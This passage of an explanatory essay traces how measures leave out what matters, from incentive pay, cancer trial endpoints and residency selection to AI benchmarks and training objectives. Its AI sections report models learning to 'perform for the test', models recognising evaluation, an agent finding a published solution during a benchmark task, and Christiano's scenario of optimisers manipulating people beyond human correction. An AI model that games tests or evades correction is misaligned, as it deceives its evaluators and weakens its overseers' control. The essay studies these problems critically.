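Flat pay is best when a worker's tasks compete for the same attention, the unmeasured one is essential and the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder remodelling a house, the owner can easily check whether the builder finished on time but not whether the builder took care over details. A bonus for punctuality would be a bad idea even if the finishing date were recorded with perfect accuracy.

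In less extreme cases the best bonus may be small but not zero. Their formula for it, in simpler notation, is

bonus = (V_M − k × V_U) / (1 + R).

V_M is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and V_U is the same for the unmeasured task. The number k is how much effort on the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of effort on the measured one. R reflects the cost of making a worker's income depend on luck, and is zero if the measure is perfectly accurate.

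A teacher's pupils might be tested on basic skills but not on higher-order thinking. If V_M is 10, V_U is 8, R is zero and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of higher-order thinking, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces a whole hour, the best bonus is 2. If higher-order thinking is also worth 12 instead of 8, the formula gives −2, which means the school would ideally penalise high test scores. Since a teacher could easily lower the scores on purpose, the school does better with no bonus. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, k is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

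The evidence in the paper is mostly about which contracts firms choose. In the electronics industry, for example, difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own salespeople instead of using independent agents, who typically work for commission. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the firms that chose flat pay did better as a result.

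Campbell describes more direct evidence of the danger, from an experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors taught struggling pupils, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. They taught the answers to questions from the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for pay that depends less on results. This might work when one person runs a machine and another maintains it. Teaching seems harder to divide, because pupils learn to reason partly by practising basic skills.

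Weaker incentives reduce pressure, but they don't supply missing information. In the model, the employer already knows that the unmeasured task matters and can ask the worker to do it, but a manager at Yankelovich's third or fourth step wouldn't know to ask.

### A measure that nobody has to game

Cancer trials are a good place to look for measures that leave something out without being gamed, because tumours don't respond to being measured. Many trials judge a drug by progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. Doctors usually assess this from scans, using fixed rules about how much a tumour has grown. Overall survival is how long the patient lives.

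HemOnc Today's *Quest for clinically meaningful PFS benefit an 'imperfect science'* (2014) cites a finding that 26 per cent of randomised drug trials for three common cancers in the late 2000s used progression-free survival as their main measure. In 2012 the oncologists Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer asked in the title of a paper whether this measure was "meaningful or simply measurable". A patient can have a better scan without living longer or feeling better. In *Progression-Free Survival Should Not Be Used as a Primary End Point* (2023), Booth, Eisenhauer and colleagues argued that regulators should approve a drug only on evidence that it benefits patients compared with the best standard care.

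The first argument for progression-free survival is speed. Friends of Cancer Research (2008) describes a long search for alternatives to overall survival that would bring effective drugs to patients sooner. Trials can also be much smaller. If a drug extends median progression-free survival from three months to six, and patients in both groups live another year after progression, median overall survival rises from 15 months to 18. With risks constant over time, a trial would need about 65 progressions or deaths for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in progression-free survival, but about 945 deaths for the same chance of detecting the difference in overall survival. A small trial that measured only overall survival would probably miss the three-month gain.

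This example assumes that patients in the two groups do equally well after their cancer progresses, but doctors need to find out whether they do. A commentary in OncLive argues that delaying progression, with acceptable side effects, is a benefit in its own right. The oncologist Bishal Gyawali disagrees in The Hospitalist, and points out that patients can live longer and better without any improvement in progression-free survival.

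How well it predicts overall survival depends on the cancer. In October 2026, *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* reported a correlation of 0.80 between treatment effects on the two measures, across 18 trials in patients whose cancer had spread to only a few places. This means that the effect on one measure explains about 64 per cent of the variation between trials in the effect on the other. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* reported 56 per cent for a chronic leukaemia.

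The results for breast cancer are less encouraging. *Breast cancer drugs* (2024), which covers drugs approved in the United States, reports a correlation of only 0.34, although the accompanying statistics suggest this may be the slope of a fitted line. If so, effects on survival were about a third as large as effects on progression. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) tested a related measure, the time until the cancer progresses again on the next treatment. This measure explained 51 per cent of the variation in survival effects across 15 trials, but 31 per cent in nine trials with longer follow-up.

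*Analysis of phase III clinical trials in metastatic NSCLC* reviewed 81 lung cancer trials. Sixty treatments improved progression-free survival, and 26 of those (43 per cent) also improved quality of life. At most four of the other 21 did, so progression-free survival gave some indication of quality of life. Overall survival was no better a guide, since 13 of the 30 treatments that extended life also improved its quality (again 43 per cent). Switching to overall survival would answer one of Booth and Eisenhauer's objections but would still leave out how patients feel, which trials have to ask them about.

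### Taking the number away

American medical schools have tried a more drastic approach. Students take an exam called Step 1, usually after their preclinical courses, as part of qualifying for a licence. Residency programmes, which train new doctors in hospitals, came to use its three-digit score to choose among applicants. According to *The US Residency Selection Process After the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, 90 per cent of programme directors in a 2020 survey considered the score when deciding whom to interview, and 55 per cent had a target score. In a survey of neurosurgery directors, 77 per cent said they had always used the score to screen candidates.

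In *On residency selection and the quantitative fallacy* (2019), the physician Bryan Carmody criticised the ranking of residency applicants by their scores on a licensing exam. An exam designed to decide who is safe to license does not necessarily show who will make the best surgeon, and programmes that rank applicants by score may overlook qualities that matter more. On 26 January 2022 the exam's administrators began reporting only whether a student had passed.

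Programmes still had to choose between applicants. *A Survey of Otolaryngology Residency Programs* notes that 556 people applied for 361 places in ear, nose and throat surgery in 2022. Many programmes turned to the next exam, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, which still had a numerical score. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* (2026) calls this an "obvious shift", and says that educators also looked more to letters of recommendation and the national ranking of an applicant's medical school.

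Some of the research consists of forecasts. For example, *Evaluating the impact of pass/fail United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 1* asked pathology programmes what they would value after the change, but it had collected its answers by September 2021, before the change happened. *Tipping the Scales* is better evidence because it uses the results of actual applications to plastic surgery. It found that programmes significantly changed which factors they prioritised once they no longer had a Step 1 score.

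The change may still have been worthwhile. Step 2 tests clinical knowledge, which is arguably closer to a resident's work, and letters can describe things that no exam covers. But low Step 1 scores were associated with later failure in specialists' board exams, so programmes lost a warning sign. And if programmes give Step 2 the weight they gave Step 1, students have the same reason to spend their time preparing for an exam. A school's ranking is another number that is easy to look up, but it describes the school rather than the student.

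### Several imperfect indicators

Campbell hoped that organisations could limit corruption by using several indicators and recognising all of them as imperfect. He noted that Soviet factories judged only by the weight of their output made the largest nails, while those judged only by the number of items made the smallest. But he admitted that the management scholar V. F. Ridgway had doubted in 1956 that more indicators would solve the problem.

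Ridgway looked at organisations that used single measures, multiple measures and composites, and found undesirable consequences with all three approaches. As Martin explains in a summary of Ridgway's paper, a worker with several measures has to judge whether doing better on one is worth doing worse on another. A composite takes that judgement away from the worker by combining the measures into a weighted total, but somebody then has to choose the weights.

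The nail factory shows how little this can help. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 100 large nails weighing 5 kilograms in total, or 1,000 small ones weighing 1 kilogram. Planners award one point per kilogram and one point per 100 nails. An hour of large nails earns 6 points and an hour of small ones earns 11, so the factory makes only small nails. If the planners raise the reward to three points per kilogram, large nails earn 16 points and small ones 13, so the factory makes only large nails. No weighting gives the manager a reason to make both. If the planners instead tracked weight and number separately and rewarded neither, they could at least see which size was running short.

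## AI benchmarks and training objectives

AI developers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If a benchmark leaves out something important, people may choose the wrong system. Developers also train each system to increase a quantity called the training objective, and if that leaves out something important, they may build the wrong system. Critics have applied Yankelovich's argument to both, but those who call it the McNamara fallacy have mainly written about benchmarks.

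### What the scores leave out

In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (2020), Jannach and Bauer applied the term to research on recommender systems, programs that choose which films or products to show each user. Researchers usually test these programs by hiding some of the users' ratings and checking how closely the program predicts them. Of 117 papers on the subject from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, over 92 per cent relied solely on tests with past data.

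Such a test doesn't measure what the recommendation changes. Suppose a shopper buys coffee in 95 per cent of weeks whether or not the shop recommends it, and buys tea in 5 per cent of weeks without a recommendation and 15 per cent with one. Predicting coffee is more accurate, but only recommending tea increases sales. Jannach and Bauer cite several studies in which results on past data didn't indicate how well a program worked in practice. They also point to signs that some reported gains came from comparing new programs with poorly tuned alternatives, which is bad measurement. Four years later, in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) complained that the vast majority of research effort went into building ever more sophisticated models.

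Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025), in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, list all four of Yankelovich's steps and say that many benchmarks suffer from the fallacy. Test writers favour multiple-choice questions because such questions are easy to score. Researchers often judge a model that predicts the properties of materials by its prediction error alone, without asking whether anyone could make the materials it recommends. Scores can then rise without helping anyone who needs a new material, which Alampara and colleagues call "phantom progress".

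In these examples, people disregard what is hard to measure, but they don't necessarily think it unimportant or nonexistent. A chemist who reports prediction error because there is no quick test of whether a material can exist outside a computer may well know that the question matters, and would welcome a better test.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Scoring relied at least partly on exact matching, which requires a model's answer to be the same as a stored one, in 81.3 per cent of the articles. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

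Convenience explains some of this. For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so the score can't measure how well a model calculates with awkward ones. The articles date from 2018 to 2024. Two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately, so the general picture is more reliable than the exact percentages.

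A benchmark may be valid even if its designers never argued that it is. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. The tests may be bad, or a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

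BBQ-accuracy is a more worrying case. It is supposed to measure bias, but its rankings of models were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. It is also often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A company could improve its model's reasoning, see the bias score rise and wrongly conclude that it had dealt with bias. Bad measurement leads to omission here because a company that has a score for bias may not notice that it hasn't measured bias.

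An accurate count can mislead too. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against using these reports to rank the companies, because each company chose its own routes and conditions. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests downtown, even if its car is worse.

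All of these failures could occur even if no developer cared about the scores. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, which Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco published in Issues in Science and Technology in summer 2026, describes a failure caused by developers competing on benchmarks. It cites Goodhart but never mentions McNamara, although Mayer-Schönberger had co-written the article that called McNamara unrepentant. In its account, benchmark results feed back into training, so models learn to "perform for the test". Gasser and his co-authors think every metric will decay in this way. They want regulators to keep checking whether scores still measure what they were meant to measure, and to give every major evaluation framework an expiry date.

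Some of the essay's evidence doesn't fit its argument. The essay notes that OpenAI found several benchmarks in the training data of GPT-4, its 2023 model, but describes their inclusion as inadvertent. If nobody put the questions there to raise the score, that is bad measurement. The essay ends with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose flawed mirror passed its tests because the testing instruments were badly calibrated, but a mirror can't learn what its examiners are looking for. The essay is more convincing when it cites evidence that advanced models can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

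### Training on what can be scored

Nguyen (2024), in *The Limits of Data*, recalls meeting a group who were developing AI to make "good art". He asked how they had defined good art for the training data, and learned that they had used Netflix's figures on engagement hours. When he objected that this might favour addictiveness over art that moves or teaches people, they asked him for a large dataset with a better definition. Their reply closely resembles Yankelovich's second step, though Nguyen's account does not cover what the system went on to produce.

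Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extends this worry to society as a whole, without naming McNamara. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, points out that trial and error works for any goal people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. But no one can use trial and error to show Bob whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society he wants.

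Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between easily measured goals and harder-to-measure ones, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers, and police might reduce complaints by suppressing them. He expected people to notice such problems and improve the measures for a while, but thought the system would eventually become too complicated for them to correct.

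He was describing what would happen if people failed to make AI systems do what they intend. In comments under the post, he said that in his median forecast people succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that the slow decline could last. He thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to reverse harms such as the pursuit of clicks on social media, while people who had lost the power to reverse them would go on to lose nearly all control of the future.

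A badly specified objective is easier to correct when its results are obviously wrong and someone checks them before acting. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his diet, the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig could see that these answers were absurd and reject them before following the diet. A recommender system acts on its answers immediately, and its owners may never notice if it makes viewing slightly worse for millions of people.

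### A theorem about what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In the paper's model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The AI maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

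The result depends on two conditions:

1. If the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

If the first condition holds, the AI will end up at or below any given level of value, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This applies whichever attributes the objective counts and whatever method the AI uses to pursue it. If the first condition fails, at least one incomplete objective is not guaranteed to cause harm.

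Suppose a video site has 100 units of effort to divide between keeping people watching (x) and showing them videos they will be glad to have seen (y). Value is ln x + ln y, but the objective includes only x.

| x (counted) | y (omitted) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

At first, pursuing the objective raises value because the site had too little of x. After the halfway point, value falls slowly and then very fast, with no lower limit as y approaches zero. A manager who watches only x sees continued improvement even while value is falling.

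If value were x + y, moving effort from y to x would leave value unchanged, and the first condition would fail. If y could not fall below 30, the AI would stop at x = 70, where value is 7.65, still better than at the start. So an incomplete objective isn't always harmful, and the harm depends partly on how far the AI can reduce what the objective leaves out.

Nobody fakes x in this example, and x is worth having. The mistake is leaving other valuable things out of the objective, and the harm is large only when the optimiser is powerful. Something similar happens in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a worker neglects other tasks when the employer pays a bonus for the measured one.

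Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to have the AI leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. If the site began with x at 20, y at 60 and 20 units of effort idle, the AI could raise x to 40, and value would rise from 7.09 to 7.78. But if x began at 20 and y at 80, no effort would be idle, and the AI could not raise x without lowering y. It is also hard to make an AI protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

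The other remedy is to let people change the objective or switch the AI off at regular intervals. Each time, the objective should count the attributes that would currently add the most value per unit of resources. When x is 20 and y is 80, another unit of x adds about 1/20 to value and giving up a unit of y subtracts about 1/80, so the site should pursue x. When both are 50, it should stop. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes. If it might waste them, only switching it off immediately guarantees against a loss.

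This second remedy works only if people can see y and know that it matters. In the model, they can see the whole state of the world, including what the objective omits.

The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on resources. But AI systems have become more capable over the past few years, and a more capable system may be able to do better both on what its developers measure and on what they don't. There is now some evidence from computer programming on whether this has happened.

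### Passing tests, pleasing reviewers and cheating

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. It discusses problems including poor construct validity and the gaming of results, which it describes as deeply interlinked. Experiments can sometimes separate these problems.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the tests written by the original programmers 38 per cent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and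 one didn't work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed.

This gap looks like a result of omission rather than pressure. METR checked that the agent hadn't cheated in the runs METR counted, and the agent never saw the tests, so keeping them secret could not have closed the gap. Pressure may still have played a part earlier, if Anthropic had trained the model on tasks that a computer could score. METR raises the general possibility that such training makes models better at whatever computers can check.

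METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a better test than the earlier study, which had a tiny sample reviewed by METR's own staff. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, working on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores code by running tests on it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. On average, the benchmark's scores were 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate.

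METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets feedback and revises the work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults, and newer models may do better.

The results give Christiano's forecast only limited support. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, as he might have predicted, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the best models of their time. Quality that the tests didn't score also improved, and most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. This suggests that developers were not yet far past the peak in the example, or that they were training for more than passing tests. It doesn't refute Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who prove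 only what happens eventually.

In 2015 American regulators learned that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests, a case that Gasser and his co-authors use as a warning for AI. The company's engineers had written software that detected when the car was being tested and changed how it ran until the test ended. Testing for more pollutants would not have helped, because the car ran differently on the road.

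An AI agent can also raise its score without doing the work. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the human programmer's own solution on GitHub. Including those runs could have made the score too high, even if the tests had covered everything that matters. But an agent may find a published solution while looking for help with the task, so these runs don't show that it was trying to cheat.

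### When people do the judging

A person can judge the quality of a design or a report, which a computer can't easily score. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommended combining several metrics with qualitative accounts and involving the people an AI system will affect. Human judges can be wrong, however. METR's maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. METR could correct for this on average, but a developer would still lose out if a reviewer happened to reject their good work.

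The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, relies on this kind of judgement. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. A large rise on such an index would be strong evidence that progress on benchmarks was at least partly real, although the index is itself a benchmark that developers have a reason to target. METR's second study provides some similar evidence, since the maintainers accepted code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a much larger share of tasks than code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

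Mathematics is a harder case. If a company judged its AI by how many open problems it solved, a mathematician could accept every solution as correct and still object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want.

This would be an unusually pure complaint about omission, because the measure is accurate. The AI has solved the problems, and its proofs are correct. Better checking would not answer the complaint, and neither would the kind of judging used in the Remote Labor Index, at least not quickly. A client can judge a finished design by looking at it, but mathematicians may need years to find out whether a proof has taught them anything.

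The company could reply that a correct proof gives mathematicians something to study. That is a good reason to keep producing proofs but a weaker reason to count them, since a proof that nobody learns from adds as much to the total as one that opens up a new field.
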